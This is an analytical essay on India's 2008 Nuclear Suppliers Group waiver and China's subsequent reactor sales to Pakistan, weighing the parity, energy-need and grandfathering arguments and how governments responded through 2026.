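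Even if India and Pakistan are alike, the Nuclear Suppliers Group could treat them equally by withdrawing India's waiver. Some critics think the group should never have granted that waiver, and that granting Pakistan one would repeat the mistake. Goldschmidt (2011) wrote in *NSG Membership* that the India decision undermined the credibility of the non-proliferation regime. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre in Washington, told the 2015 hearing that Bob Corker, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, regretted voting for the India deal.

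Pakistan can rightly answer that the choice is between one exemption and two, since nobody is trying to withdraw India's waiver. But Pakistan can also be compared with the more than 180 states that have given up the right to nuclear weapons and opened their whole programmes to inspectors. Those states had to accept these terms to qualify for nuclear trade, and each exemption gives that trade to a state that refused the terms. Sokolski pointed out that Israel could claim an exemption on the same grounds as Pakistan.

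China's stated policy doesn't help Pakistan's case for parity much either. *Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement dated 27 May 2010, supports nuclear cooperation by members of the treaty on condition that they strictly fulfil their obligations under it. It does not mention states outside the treaty. Chinese companies signed the construction contract for Chashma-3 and 4 the following month.

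### Strategic balance in South Asia

The argument from strategic balance is that Pakistan should get a similar deal because India's deal frees uranium for weapons. India mines little uranium, and its power reactors and weapons programme both draw on that supply. If India can import fuel for its civil reactors, it can put more of its own uranium into bombs, and Pakistan falls behind. A rough balance between the two countries helps keep the peace, so the argument goes, and the governments that upset it should restore it. Pakistan made this case to the United States, and Joshi reports that it also cited the imbalance when objecting to proposals for a treaty to end the production of weapons material.

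The uranium premise is plausible. Sokolski accepted it at the hearing even though he opposed a deal for Pakistan, saying the waiver had let India devote more of its "meager" domestic uranium to military purposes. He gave no figures, so his statement is better evidence that India could do this than of how much it has done.

But selling Pakistan power reactors does little to correct the imbalance. Joshi notes that the size of Pakistan's arsenal depends on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, the reactors at Khushab and its stock of uranium, and some Indian analysts concluded that inspected reactors at Chashma would not add much to it. Imported uranium frees India's own supply for weapons because India already had a fleet of reactors to refuel. A new reactor that runs on Chinese fuel does not free any Pakistani uranium, because Pakistan was not fuelling it before. If the reactors did help Pakistan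 make bombs, other governments would have a strong reason to oppose the sale.

Pakistan might reply that it wants equal standing with India. For decades the United States dealt with the two countries as a pair and considered how a favour to one would affect its relations with the other. The nuclear deal was a prominent break with that habit, a shift diplomats call "de-hyphenation", and Joshi thinks Pakistan wanted its own deal largely to reverse it. A civil reactor can help with that even if it contributes nothing to a weapon.

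It is hard to see why other governments owe Pakistan equal standing with India. Haqqani, the former ambassador who had asked for the agreement in 2010, came to criticise the idea. In 2015, when he was at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he told Congress that parity with India was the only reason Pakistan's leaders wanted a deal. He compared Pakistan's ambition to Belgium trying to rival France or Germany, since India has six times Pakistan's population. By then he fiercely opposed the Pakistani military, which may bias his account of its motives, but he also knew the policy from having represented it as ambassador.

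Daniel Markey of Johns Hopkins University raised a deeper problem at the same hearing, which is that India arms against China as well as Pakistan. Forces large enough to deter China will look menacing to Pakistan, while forces sized for Pakistan alone would leave India exposed to China. No level of Indian strength satisfies everyone, so there may be no balance to restore. China is also in an awkward position to offer to restore one, since its own forces are part of the reason India arms.

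### The need for energy

A simpler argument is that Pakistan should be able to buy reactors because it is short of electricity, which nuclear plants can provide, and India received its exemption partly to meet the same need. Pakistani officials said that Chashma-3 and 4 were crucial to a target of 8,800 megawatts of nuclear power by 2030. According to Rediff, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, told reporters shortly before the Vienna meeting that all countries had the right to develop nuclear energy while observing their non-proliferation obligations.

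Few people dispute Pakistan's electricity shortage, but many have doubted that reactors would solve it. Joshi cited an estimate that Chashma-3 and 4 would cover only 20 percent of the shortfall, and not for at least six years. Sokolski thought nuclear power could never meet more than a small fraction of Pakistan's needs. He said that only about half of Pakistanis could connect to the central grid, and that the utilities lost much of their electricity to theft and failed to collect payment for much of the rest. The World Bank and other development lenders had funded efforts to fix problems like these.

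Nuclear power has turned out to supply more than the small fraction Sokolski expected. In October 2026 a Pakistani diplomat, Syed Atif Raza, told the UN General Assembly that the country's six reactors met about 20 percent of its energy needs, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for equitable, non-discriminatory civil nuclear cooperation at UN* (2026). Raza presumably meant electricity, and his figure is slightly above the 17 percent in World Nuclear News. Sokolski may still be right that Pakistan would have done more good by spending the same money on the grid.

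The premise that need creates a right to buy is harder to defend. Many countries lack electricity, and the full-scope rule makes no exception for them. Pakistan could buy reactors from any willing supplier if it opened all its nuclear plants to inspection. Raza defended the right to nuclear energy "consistent with their respective non-proliferation and international legal obligations". The word "respective" helps Pakistan's case because Pakistan has never accepted the treaty's obligations. But the NSG's rule is a commitment by suppliers, so whether Pakistan has kept its own promises does not settle whether China may sell.

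Joshi also noticed that Pakistan began asking for a deal on energy grounds only after the United States had offered one to India, and suspects that energy was not the real motive. That may be so, but a government can have a real energy shortage and also want to keep up with a rival. Of the three arguments, only the one about energy describes a need that China's sales meet. The reactors supply electricity whether or not the NSG approves of them, whereas equal treatment would require a decision by the group.

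### What each country offered and received

If the group had considered a waiver for Pakistan on India's terms, Pakistan would have had no closed civil plants to open to inspectors. Its power reactors were already under inspection, and the plants that remained closed were military. India could offer civil plants that inspectors had not been allowed to see. According to Parekh, it agreed to place fourteen existing reactors under safeguards. India's Additional Protocol came into force in 2014.

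| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Civil power reactors | Agreed to open fourteen to inspection, of its own choosing | All under inspection already |
| Military plants | Closed to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
| Limits on making weapons material | None | None |
| Record as an exporter | No counterpart to the Khan network | Khan network sold enrichment technology to three states |
| Permission from the NSG | Waiver in 2008 | None |
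| Possible suppliers of reactors | Any member of the group | China |

Perversely, Pakistan had less to bargain with than India partly because its civil reactors were already open to inspectors. To offer something valuable, it would have had to accept limits on its weapons programme, which India had not done. Perkovich thought this made an American deal with Pakistan impossible, because Pakistan insisted on terms with no more limits than India's and the United States would never agree to them.

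India's waiver also allows it to buy from any supplier in the group, while Pakistan depends on China. Pakistan has suggested that Japan, which was negotiating with India, consider a similar arrangement with Pakistan. A wider choice of suppliers might not have brought Pakistan many more reactors, because few would have matched China's credit. China reportedly offered soft loans for up to 82 percent of the cost of Chashma-3 and 4, and Pakistani officials said that they could not have gone ahead without generous terms. Pakistan has contracted for five Chinese reactors since 2009 without a waiver, but it lacks the acceptance that India gained from its waiver.

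### China at the Vienna meeting

China had one moment of great leverage on Pakistan's behalf, in September 2008, when it could have made equal treatment a condition of its consent to the Indian waiver. Its officials revealed little about their position beforehand. In a US embassy cable released by WikiLeaks, a Chinese official named Zhang told the Americans that China understood India's need for nuclear energy and hoped for a "balanced approach" that also maintained non-proliferation standards.

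In *China ‘overestimated’ the strength of India’s critics at NSG*, the Indian journalist Varadarajan reconstructed what followed from interviews with diplomats who were present. China quietly supported several proposals from the six governments that led the resistance. On Friday, 5 September, its delegates suggested many small changes, including language that would have allowed "other states", meaning Pakistan, to seek a similar waiver. Nearly every delegation, including the six, rejected that addition.

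That evening the Chinese delegates asked for an adjournment, saying they needed instructions from Beijing. They met separately with the Americans for hours. Around midnight the two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room, and a junior colleague stayed behind. When the session ended, Austria, China, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand had still not agreed. India then telephoned the Chinese ambassador in New Delhi to formally request support. Japan agreed first and China next, a few hours before the group adopted the waiver.

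Indian officials were angry. The national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, said that China's president and prime minister had both promised India that China "would not be a problem", according to another report in Dawn. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said he was "shocked" by the accusation and that China had told India of its support before the group reached consensus. Varadarajan accepts Yang's account as literally true, though China told India only on the final morning.

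The diplomats disagreed about what China had wanted. One from the group of six believed that China hoped to delay the waiver until India walked away and the six took the blame. A European envoy thought that the Chinese delegates were annoyed at the Americans for not consulting them and held out to teach them a lesson. Others described China's interventions as moderate. All these sources are anonymous, and the six had reasons to want another country seen as resisting the waiver. But the sources agree that China stalled on the last night. Its delegation asked for instructions when, as one diplomat noted, it was already morning in Beijing, which suggests that it wanted to slow things down.

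China's failed amendment matters more than its motives for the delay. China asked for an opening for Pakistan, almost everyone else refused, and China let India's waiver pass anyway. Evidently it wanted parity for Pakistan enough to ask for it, but not enough to veto the waiver and quarrel openly with both India and the United States.

After the decision, Cheng Jingye, the head of the Chinese delegation, said China hoped the group would "equally address the aspirations of all parties" for peaceful nuclear power while keeping to the non-proliferation mechanism. The Press Trust of India and most readers took this as a reference to Pakistan, though Cheng did not name the country or propose a decision. He added that China would cooperate with all parties in line with its international obligations. He thus left open the possibility of sales without saying that the group had to approve them.

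### Why China never sought a waiver for Pakistan

Joshi notes that China never asked the NSG to exempt Pakistan, either for the particular reactors or as broadly as the group had exempted India. The most obvious reason is that the request would have failed. The group had just refused even to mention "other states", and in 2010 Markey put the chance of Congress or the NSG approving a deal like India's for Pakistan at zero.

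Asking for a waiver and being refused would also have left China worse off than not asking. The request would have conceded that the sale needed a waiver, which would have made it hard for China to argue that an old agreement already covered the reactors. If China had gone ahead after a refusal, it would have been openly defying the group. By relying on the old agreement, China limited the dispute to how a clause should be interpreted.

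A waiver would have had drawbacks for Pakistan too. India had to make public commitments to get one, and other governments would surely have demanded more from Pakistan because of the Khan network. Joshi doubted that Pakistan would accept intrusive oversight and thought China unlikely to ask for it. Haqqani told Congress that Pakistani officials saw no advantage in joining the NSG, since they already got their nuclear supplies from China. This is partly guesswork about motives, but each of these considerations gave China a reason not to seek a waiver for Pakistan.

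### Do the two defences fit together?

The grandfathering and parity arguments conflict if both are taken as statements of fact. Under grandfathering, an old agreement covers the reactors, so the full-scope rule does not apply to them and Pakistan needs no exemption. Parity assumes that Pakistan needs the exemption India got, which would mean that the rule does apply and China has been selling reactors without permission.

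China could reply that these are alternative arguments. Lawyers often argue that a client did not sign a contract and that, if he did, the contract is void. It is not dishonest to say that the rule does not cover these reactors and that, even if it does, the group ought to make an exception.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't justify selling reactors to Pakistan without a waiver. A case for an exception should be made to whoever can grant one. India waited for the NSG's decision rather than importing reactors in 2005 on the grounds that it deserved an exemption. If every premise of the parity claim were true, it would follow that the group should grant Pakistan a waiver, which China never asked it to do.

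The grandfathering and parity arguments are compatible on a more charitable reading. Grandfathering might be the reason China is allowed to sell the reactors, and parity the reason other governments should tolerate the sales, given what they allowed for India. But then the permission has to come entirely from the old agreements. That is barely tenable for Chashma-3 and 4, if the 2003 agreement contains what China implies. For the Karachi reactors and Chashma-5, the old agreements leave a gap in the legal case that parity can't fill.

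### The contest over membership since 2016

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. India could already import nuclear goods, so membership would mainly bring it recognition and a voice in the group's decisions. The members met in Seoul in June and did not admit India. China was the most prominent opponent, but Switzerland and Austria also objected on non-proliferation grounds, according to *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International. The commentary judged that the United States had less leverage than in 2008.

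China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The NSG treats membership of that treaty, or of an equivalent one, as a factor, and Parekh argues that an applicant need not satisfy every factor. He points out that France belonged to the group long before it joined the treaty in 1992. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because France, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, could have signed at any time without giving up its weapons.

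China then proposed that the group first agree on how to treat all applicants outside the treaty, and only then discuss particular countries. Members first formally discussed the general question in Vienna in November 2016. The Hindu reported that China afterwards again linked membership to the treaty, but India TV quoted Chinese spokeswoman Hua Chunying as also calling for a "non-discriminatory solution that applies to all non-NPT countries". A strict treaty requirement would keep out both India and Pakistan for good, while a common standard might let both in. Under either position, India could not join on terms closed to Pakistan.

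The order of entry matters because the Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus. Perkovich warned that once India was a member, it could block Pakistan forever. China, Pakistan's friend inside the group, had strong reason to prevent that, and in 2016 it only had to withhold its agreement. Vetoing India's waiver in 2008 would have left China almost alone, but in 2016 other members were also holding out, and a delay did China little harm.

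China's insistence on the treaty seemed at odds with its reactor sales to Pakistan. In August 2016, about two months after the Seoul meeting, Hua said that the sales accorded with the NSG's principles, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*. She was responding to a report in which the Arms Control Association had given China an "F" for its export controls. Joining a suppliers' group and buying from one of its members are separate matters, but China treated not having signed the treaty as a serious obstacle to India's membership and as no obstacle to selling Pakistan the two Karachi reactors.

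The dispute has barely changed since. When Nisha Biswal, a US assistant secretary of state, called China the "one outlier" near the end of the Obama administration, Hua replied that membership should not be a "farewell gift", IBTimes UK reported. In June 2019 China said there would be no discussion of India's entry until the members had a plan for states outside the treaty (Udayavani's *China rules out India’s nuke club NSG entry without talks on treaty* (2019)). Its spokesman Lu Kang denied that anyone was blocking India and said the group was following its procedures, according to Scroll.in's *China says NSG summit will not discuss possibility of India’s entry*.

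The Nuclear Suppliers Group had admitted neither India nor Pakistan when it met in Cape Town in July 2025, and its chair's statement again described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the cornerstone of non-proliferation (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2025). India is still gathering endorsements from individual governments. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in June 2026 (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms*). That October, India urged other countries at the United Nations to keep sensitive technology with military uses away from states like Pakistan, citing links to terrorism (IANS, *India urges nations to prevent countries like Pakistan from acquiring weaponisable sensitive*, 2026). Four days later, Raza made Pakistan's case there for equitable nuclear cooperation.

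## Did the India exemption cause the sale to Pakistan?

On 18 October 2008, six weeks after the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China had agreed to build Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Acton (2008), in *China Pakistan Nuclear Deal*, found it hard to imagine China announcing this without the US–India deal. Five years later, IDSA concluded that none of China's nuclear transfers to Pakistan were related to that deal. But Acton was writing about the announcement, while IDSA's evidence concerns the plan behind it. China may have made the plan without considering an exemption for India, but still waited for the exemption before acting.

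### Four possibilities

The exemption may have given China a new reason to sell, removed an obstacle to a sale it already wanted, or changed only the year of the sale. It may also have been a pretext, in which case China would have sold the same reactors at the same time without it. These possibilities differ in what China would have done if the Nuclear Suppliers Group had turned India down.

| Role of the exemption | If the NSG had refused India | Evidence to expect |
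|---|---|---|
| Cause | No sale, because China would not have wanted one | No serious plan before July 2005 |
| Removed an obstacle | No sale, although China wanted one | An earlier plan, a halt for political reasons, and a revival soon after the waiver |
| Changed the timing | A sale in some other year | An earlier plan, and reasons to sell that did not depend on the waiver |
| Pretext | The same sale at the same time | Steady progress before and after the waiver, with India used only as an argument |

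If an obstacle to a sale would have disappeared within a few years anyway, removing it only changes when the sale happens.

### The sequence from 2003 to 2010

The table lists China's dealings with Pakistan alongside the progress of the US–India deal. Several dates come from *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The dates for the 2009 contract and the loans come from *China Eximbank provides $474 million buyer's credit loan*, an entry in AidData's database of Chinese lending. The main source for early 2006 is C3S's *US Nod for Chashma III & IV* (2010), by B. Raman, a retired Indian official.

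| Date | China and Pakistan | The US–India deal |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Memorandum on Chashma-2 | |
| May 2004 | Contract for Chashma-2, shortly before China joins the NSG | |
| April 2005 | Pakistani officials announce an agreement on two more 300-megawatt reactors | |
| July 2005 | | Bush and Singh announce the deal |
| February 2006 | Pakistan asks for six more reactors, and China reportedly agrees in principle to two | |
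| August 2006 | A Chinese official denies any plan | |
| November 2006 | China declines to sign a memorandum on two reactors | |
| December 2006 | | Bush signs the Hyde Act |
| June 2008 | Pakistan announces plans for Chashma-3 and 4 | |
| September 2008 | Pakistani planners take up the project | NSG waiver |
| October 2008 | China and Pakistan sign an agreement on the two reactors | The United States and India sign their agreement |
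| April 2009 | Contract worth $2.37 billion | |
| February–April 2010 | Chinese loans | |
| June 2010 | Main construction contract | |
| September 2010 | China's foreign ministry confirms the sale | |

China later said that a 2003 agreement covered the two reactors, but the known events of that year were about other matters. According to Business Recorder's *China signs deal to build Chashma-II nuclear power plant*, the March memorandum was for Chashma-2, and in November the Chinese and Pakistani presidents resolved only to expand technical cooperation.

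The plan for more reactors was public by April 2005. It then stalled from November 2006 to October 2008, and the debate over whether the India exemption caused the sale is largely about that delay.

### The plan of April 2005

IDSA argues from the order of events that the Indian deal cannot have prompted the Chinese one. Bush and Singh kept their deal so secret that even senior members of Congress knew nothing of it before 18 July 2005. Pakistani officials had announced their agreement with China three months earlier, and the *Financial Times* reported it.

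*Harnessing nuclear energy* (Dawn, 2008), by a former head of Pakistan's State Engineering Corporation, supports the early date. It traces the project to an offer from Wen Jiabao in April 2005. The first additional units were to be updated copies of Chashma-2.

Although this shows that the exemption did not give China the idea, China might not have carried out the plan without it. Reactors announced for Pakistan have often not been built. In January 2006 the *Financial Times* reported talks on up to eight Chinese reactors of 600 megawatts each, for $7–10 billion, according to The Daily Star's *Pakistan in talks to buy Chinese N-reactors* (2006). China has never built one of that size in Pakistan. Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed a construction agreement for a fifth reactor at Chashma in November 2010 and another in February 2013, but the final contracts for Chashma-5 date from June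 2023.

In IDSA's favour, China eventually built two reactors of about 300 megawatts, as the officials had said in 2005. That makes the April plan look more serious than the talk of eight reactors. But China backed away from the plan in 2006, which IDSA does not explain.

### Why China held back in 2006

During 2006 Pakistan seemed close to an agreement. On a state visit to Beijing in February, President Pervez Musharraf asked for six reactors. By Raman's account, the Chinese agreed in principle to supply two 300-megawatt reactors, with four more to follow. Officials then prepared for President Hu Jintao's visit to Pakistan in November. The Pakistanis were so confident that they set up a task force to choose sites.

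A leaked American cable dated 1 September, US Embassy Beijing's *PRC/Pakistan* (2006), seems to contradict this. It reports a conversation with Wang Xilin, who dealt with Pakistan at China's foreign ministry. She said China had "no plans at this time" to provide more reactors, called Pakistani press reports "nonsense", and promised that China would strictly observe its obligations as an NSG member. A day earlier, a Pakistani diplomat in Beijing, Naveed Safdar Bokhari, had told the Americans that "no one should be surprised" if the two countries agreed on more reactors.

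Joshi takes the cable as evidence for a link with India, since China denied any plan in 2006 and reversed itself after the waiver. The denial is weak evidence, because Wang was a mid-level official talking to the government most likely to object, while her own government was apparently preparing an agreement. Her phrase "at this time" also didn't rule out a later sale. Her citing the 1986 agreement with Pakistan only as the basis for Chashma-2 is more telling. If China already believed that old agreements covered two more reactors, she had an obvious opportunity to say so.

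What China did that November is better evidence than what Wang said in August. Hu visited Pakistan and spoke only of stronger cooperation on energy. C3S's *Hu's Visit to Pakistan* (2006) describes a last-minute Chinese decision not to initial a memorandum on the two reactors. Accounts of the reason differ:

- **Uncertainty over India.** Pakistani diplomats said that China was holding back because it was unclear whether the US–India deal would win approval, Hibbs reported for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.
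- **American objections.** Raman passes on speculation from Pakistani sources that Bush, meeting Hu in Hanoi days before the visit, told him that new reactors would need the NSG's clearance. Dawn also reported, on the eve of the visit, that the group's guidelines constrained China.
- **Publicity.** Business Recorder's *Two nuclear power plants approved by government* (2009) quotes unnamed sources who said that China shelved the project after press coverage because it did not want a controversy.
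- **Pakistan's indecision.** The former engineering chief writing in Dawn blamed Pakistan's planners, who switched to 1,000-megawatt reactors that China could not yet export and then approached the United States and South Korea.

None of these explanations comes from a Chinese official. The first is the only direct testimony that China was waiting for the Indian deal, and it comes from Pakistan, the disappointed customer. If either of the first two is right, the waiver mattered, because after September 2008 the United States could no longer tell China that the rule applied to everyone. If the problem was publicity or the size of the reactors, the project could have revived at any time, even without the waiver.

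China had another reason to wait, which would explain the delay even without American pressure. In 2006 it was arguing against India's exemption, and a new reactor deal with Pakistan would have badly undercut that argument. In US Embassy Beijing's *PRC/India* (2006), a Chinese arms control official admitted that his government was among the NSG members with concerns, and the embassy recalled an earlier Chinese warning that the US–India deal could "unravel the NSG" as other countries sought exemptions.

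### The revival in 2008

Pakistan returned to the smaller reactors before India had its waiver. It announced plans for Chashma-3 and 4 in June 2008, before the IAEA's board had approved India's safeguards agreement. According to World Nuclear News' *Pakistan set to approve new Chashma units*, a Pakistani planning body was due to consider the project, priced at about 139 billion rupees ($1.8 billion), on 18 September, twelve days after the waiver. That is hardly enough time to design and cost two reactors, so Pakistan was not waiting for the group's decision.

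China's consent came later. NS Energy reported that President Asif Ali Zardari asked for the reactors during his visit to Beijing in October and received a favourable response, which suggests that China had not committed itself before then. This fits the idea that the waiver removed an obstacle for China. But it was also Zardari's first visit to China as president, and the two governments signed twelve accords. China might well have wanted to give an ally's new and financially desperate government something substantial, even without the India waiver.

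Two other changes in 2008 could have helped the project. China set up a National Energy Administration that year, and Chinese officials later told Hibbs that the agency would support reactor exports to Pakistan. Pakistan also gave up on 1,000-megawatt units and was again asking for a model that China could supply. With so many changes in one year, the six-week interval between the waiver and the announcement is suggestive but proves little by itself.

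Some observers predicted the connection in advance, which is stronger evidence than explanations offered afterwards. In March 2006, The Daily Star's *US-India nuke deal may hurt N Korea talks* (2006) reported that experts thought the American offer to India could push China to make more nuclear deals in the region. The experts may have known that talks with Pakistan were already under way, so the prediction was not very hard to make.

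### What Chinese officials said about India

China defended the sale on legal grounds seventeen months before its officials told Hibbs, in March 2010, that India's exemption helped to justify it. US Embassy Beijing's cable *VFM He Yafei and Ambassador Discuss Financial Situation, Pakistan* (2008), dated 27 October, reports that the American ambassador warned He Yafei, a vice foreign minister, that Chinese support for Chashma-3 and 4 would violate China's commitments to the NSG. He Yafei answered that the two reactors continued the original Chashma project and so fell under the grandfathering clause. By the embassy's account, he did not mention India's waiver, which was then seven weeks old.

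He Yafei also gave an economic reason. Pakistan was negotiating with the International Monetary Fund for support, and without more reactors it would have to import fuel for its power stations, which would strain its budget further.

Chinese leaders apparently spoke differently to Pakistan. According to Rediff, Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, said after the October visit that China had objected to the "discriminatory nature" of the US–India deal and thought Pakistan should get a similar one. China had also said inside the NSG that it favoured the Indian exemption on a principle of "non-discrimination", the Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported.

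So China used both arguments from the start and chose between them depending on the listener. It gave a legal answer to an American ambassador who alleged a breach, and sympathy to a Pakistani government with a grievance. These statements are poor evidence of why China sold the reactors, but they do count against the idea that the exemption was mainly a pretext. A government looking for a pretext would surely have cited the exemption to the Americans, who had just obtained it and would have found the comparison hardest to answer.

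### China's other reasons to sell

China's nuclear help to Pakistan is decades old. Joshi writes that it included weapons-grade uranium and warhead designs, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and that analysts generally attribute it to a wish to contain India. Given that history, China did not need an American example to want to sell Pakistan power stations. The history is a weaker guide to China's conduct after it joined the NSG in 2004. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, thought that China had followed the group's rules since then and was ready to go ahead with sales to Pakistan only once American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were poised to sell to India.

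China's wish to balance India makes the effect of the exemption hard to isolate. China was presumably worried about the whole US–India partnership, and nuclear trade was one part of that. If the NSG had refused the waiver, the partnership would have survived, and China would still have had this reason to support Pakistan.

Pai (2013), in *Chinese grandfathering and the Asian nuclear balance*, interprets the sales as tit for tat, with China showing the United States that it could break the group's norms without penalty. That explanation fits the later sales better than it fits Chashma-3 and 4. China told the American ambassador that it was keeping the rule, which a government trying to flaunt a breach would not do. If Business Recorder's sources were right, China had also dropped the project once because newspapers noticed it.

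Commercial motives explain some of the timing. Hibbs reported that the state company CNNC negotiated the two reactors to keep itself at work in Pakistan after Chashma-2. The schedule supports this, since Chashma-2 entered commercial operation in May 2011 and construction of Chashma-3 began on 28 May. To move straight from one reactor to the next, the companies needed a contract by about 2009 or 2010, whether or not India received a waiver. But CNNC as a whole had plenty of other work, so the Pakistani orders at most kept an experienced overseas team together. The company employed more than 100,000 people, and Chinese officials were talking of raising the country's nuclear capacity from 9 gigawatts to more than 70 by 2020.

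China also wanted to export reactors. Bezlova (2006), in *Snubbed by US, Pakistan Doing Nuclear Deal With China*, reported that officials openly described selling abroad as a long-term goal, and Pakistan was the obvious first customer. But Chashma-3 and 4 were small reactors of an old design, and another pair would not have impressed many other buyers.

The financing suggests that China was not selling mainly for profit. According to AidData, China's export-import bank lent Pakistan $1 billion at 2 percent interest and 731 million yuan at 1 percent, both over twenty years, and a further $474 million at 6 percent. Few lenders would have offered Pakistan 1 or 2 percent on commercial terms, so China was evidently willing to subsidize the sales for the sake of the relationship, its export record, or both. Those motives predated the waiver and would have existed without it.

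### The later sales

India's exemption has much less to do with the two large reactors at Karachi. Pakistan had wanted 1,000-megawatt units since 2005, but in 2007 China put off developing its exportable design of that size. According to the World Nuclear Association, the plan was revived in 2013, when China approached Pakistan with a new model, the ACP1000. World Nuclear News' *Commitment for new Pakistan reactors* reported that Pakistan's top economic committee had approved funds for two of them, and the companies signed the contracts in Shanghai at the end of August.

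The sale therefore followed the reactor's availability. The export motive is convincing here, because China needed a first foreign customer for a model it hoped to sell widely. The World Nuclear Association links the Karachi agreements to the concessions for India, saying that China has deepened its cooperation with Pakistan since 2008, but this shows only that the cooperation grew after the concessions. By 2013 China also had a more recent precedent, since it was already building Chashma-3 and 4 and the NSG had not stopped it. The Indian exemption may have helped indirectly by making that earlier sale easier.

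For Chashma-5 even the indirect link is weak, because the NSG's treatment of India does not explain why China and Pakistan settled in 2023. Thirteen years passed between the first construction agreement and the final contracts, and money was one of the remaining difficulties. China offered to provide 85 percent of the cost, but Pakistan's ability to raise the rest depended on new taxes, spending cuts and higher electricity prices.

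### How likely is each possibility?

The exemption very probably did not create China's wish to sell Chashma-3 and 4, because the April 2005 plan came before it. It is also unlikely that the exemption was only a pretext. If it had been, China would have signed when it was ready, but it did not sign in November 2006, when an agreement was prepared, its president was in Islamabad and Pakistan was eager to buy.

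The exemption probably removed a political obstacle. It changed nothing in the rule as it applied to Pakistan, and China's legal argument was no better in October 2008 than it had been two years before. But the argument had become politically easier to use, because the United States had just persuaded the group to set the same rule aside for its own partner, India, and any objection to Chashma-3 and 4 would invite that comparison. This explanation fits both the halt and the revival, though it depends heavily on what Pakistani diplomats and Raman's sources said about 2006.

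If the NSG had refused India in 2008, China would more likely than not still have sold Pakistan further reactors by the mid-2010s. It could hardly have broken the rule for Pakistan a few weeks after helping to uphold it against India. But it would still have had a long-standing ally short of electricity, an old agreement to cite, and, by 2013, a new reactor to sell. On that view, the exemption made the sale easier and brought it forward by some years, but did not decide whether it would happen.

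The answer is different if the comparison is with a world in which Bush and Singh never proposed an exemption. If China was waiting in 2006 to see what India would get, then without the proposal it might have signed with Pakistan that November. In that case, the American initiative delayed the sale by two years before making it easier.

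## How other governments responded, and what followed

By the spring of 2010 other governments knew that China was preparing to sell Pakistan two more reactors, and the United States had told China that it would need the NSG's permission. China never asked, and has since finished four of the five disputed reactors and is building the fifth. The NSG has never approved any of them, but its members' objections had no consequences, and the sales became routine.

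### The meetings of 2010 and 2011

In May 2010, before the NSG met, an American official explained the US position to the magazine Arms Control Today. The official said that China had declared only the first two Chashma reactors when it joined the group, and that building more without an exception agreed by consensus would be "inconsistent with NSG guidelines" (Horner, in *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal*).

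The group held its annual meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand, from 21 to 25 June. The sale was not on the agenda, but ten members asked China to explain it, according to The Washington Times (2010). China's delegates read out their short assurance that all Chinese exports would follow the guidelines. The state company CNNC had removed from its website a statement about the February agreement to finance the reactors.

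The other members disagreed about what China should do. The United States wanted it to request an exemption. Some members thought a request would be worse than the sale, because China could pressure them one by one and threaten to leave the group if they refused. Hibbs (2010), in *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reported that some governments considered a grandfathering claim the least damaging outcome, though he doubted it would be credible. These governments were willing to accept a doubtful reading of the rule to avoid a fight over changing it.

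The statement issued after the meeting said only that members had heard "briefings on developments concerning non-NSG States" and thought it worthwhile to keep consulting. It did not name China or Pakistan, but diplomats cited in *NSG discusses China-Pakistan deal, defers new ENR rules* (Varadarajan, 2010) said the phrase referred to Chashma. Britain was blunter, saying that the time was "not yet right" for a civil nuclear deal with Pakistan, according to Global Issues' *White House Low-Key on China-Pakistan Nuke Deal* (2010).

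On 22 July Vann Van Diepen, the acting US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, testified before a House subcommittee. The Washington Times reported that he said the United States would vote against an exemption, and *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Kan, repeated this. The transcript, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2010), is less clear. Representative Ed Royce asked whether the administration would "advance the position in opposition". Van Diepen said yes, because the administration did not support any activity inconsistent with the guidelines. He may have meant that it opposed a sale without an exemption, not that it opposed the exemption itself.

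He told Royce that the United States could block an exemption, but that if China went ahead without one, "the group per se can't block the sale". This gave China little reason to apply for an exemption.

American policy towards Pakistan made the message even less clear. That same week, Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, had told Pakistani journalists that the United States was committed to pursuing civil nuclear cooperation with their country, though it might take years. Henry Sokolski suspected that the administration wanted to control the terms of a Chinese sale more than to prevent it.

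The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement for Chashma-3 and 4 on 8 March 2011. No member objected, Joshi notes, and the United States supported it. A State Department official said that safeguards gave assurance that the reactors would serve civilian purposes, and that concerns about the sale belonged in the NSG (Horner, in *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*). Treating the two issues separately was reasonable, since an inspected reactor is better than an uninspected one. But it meant that no government opposed the project at the one formal international decision it needed.

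Ten days later Robert Blake, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, told reporters in Beijing that new reactors such as Chashma-3 and 4 "would be inconsistent with" the commitments China made when it joined the NSG. He said the United States wanted to support Pakistan's energy development in other ways. The United States had asked China to tell the group the scope and details of its planned cooperation and was still waiting.

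At the next annual meeting, in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, on 23 and 24 June 2011, the United States and European countries again expressed concern and asked for information. This time China's delegates gave a reason, saying that the two reactors came under the agreement grandfathered in 2004. One diplomat said "that is as far as they feel they need to go", according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The public statement did not mention Chashma because, a European official said, "it is a very sensitive topic". By then Pakistani officials had told Hibbs that they were starting work on the foundations of Chashma-3.

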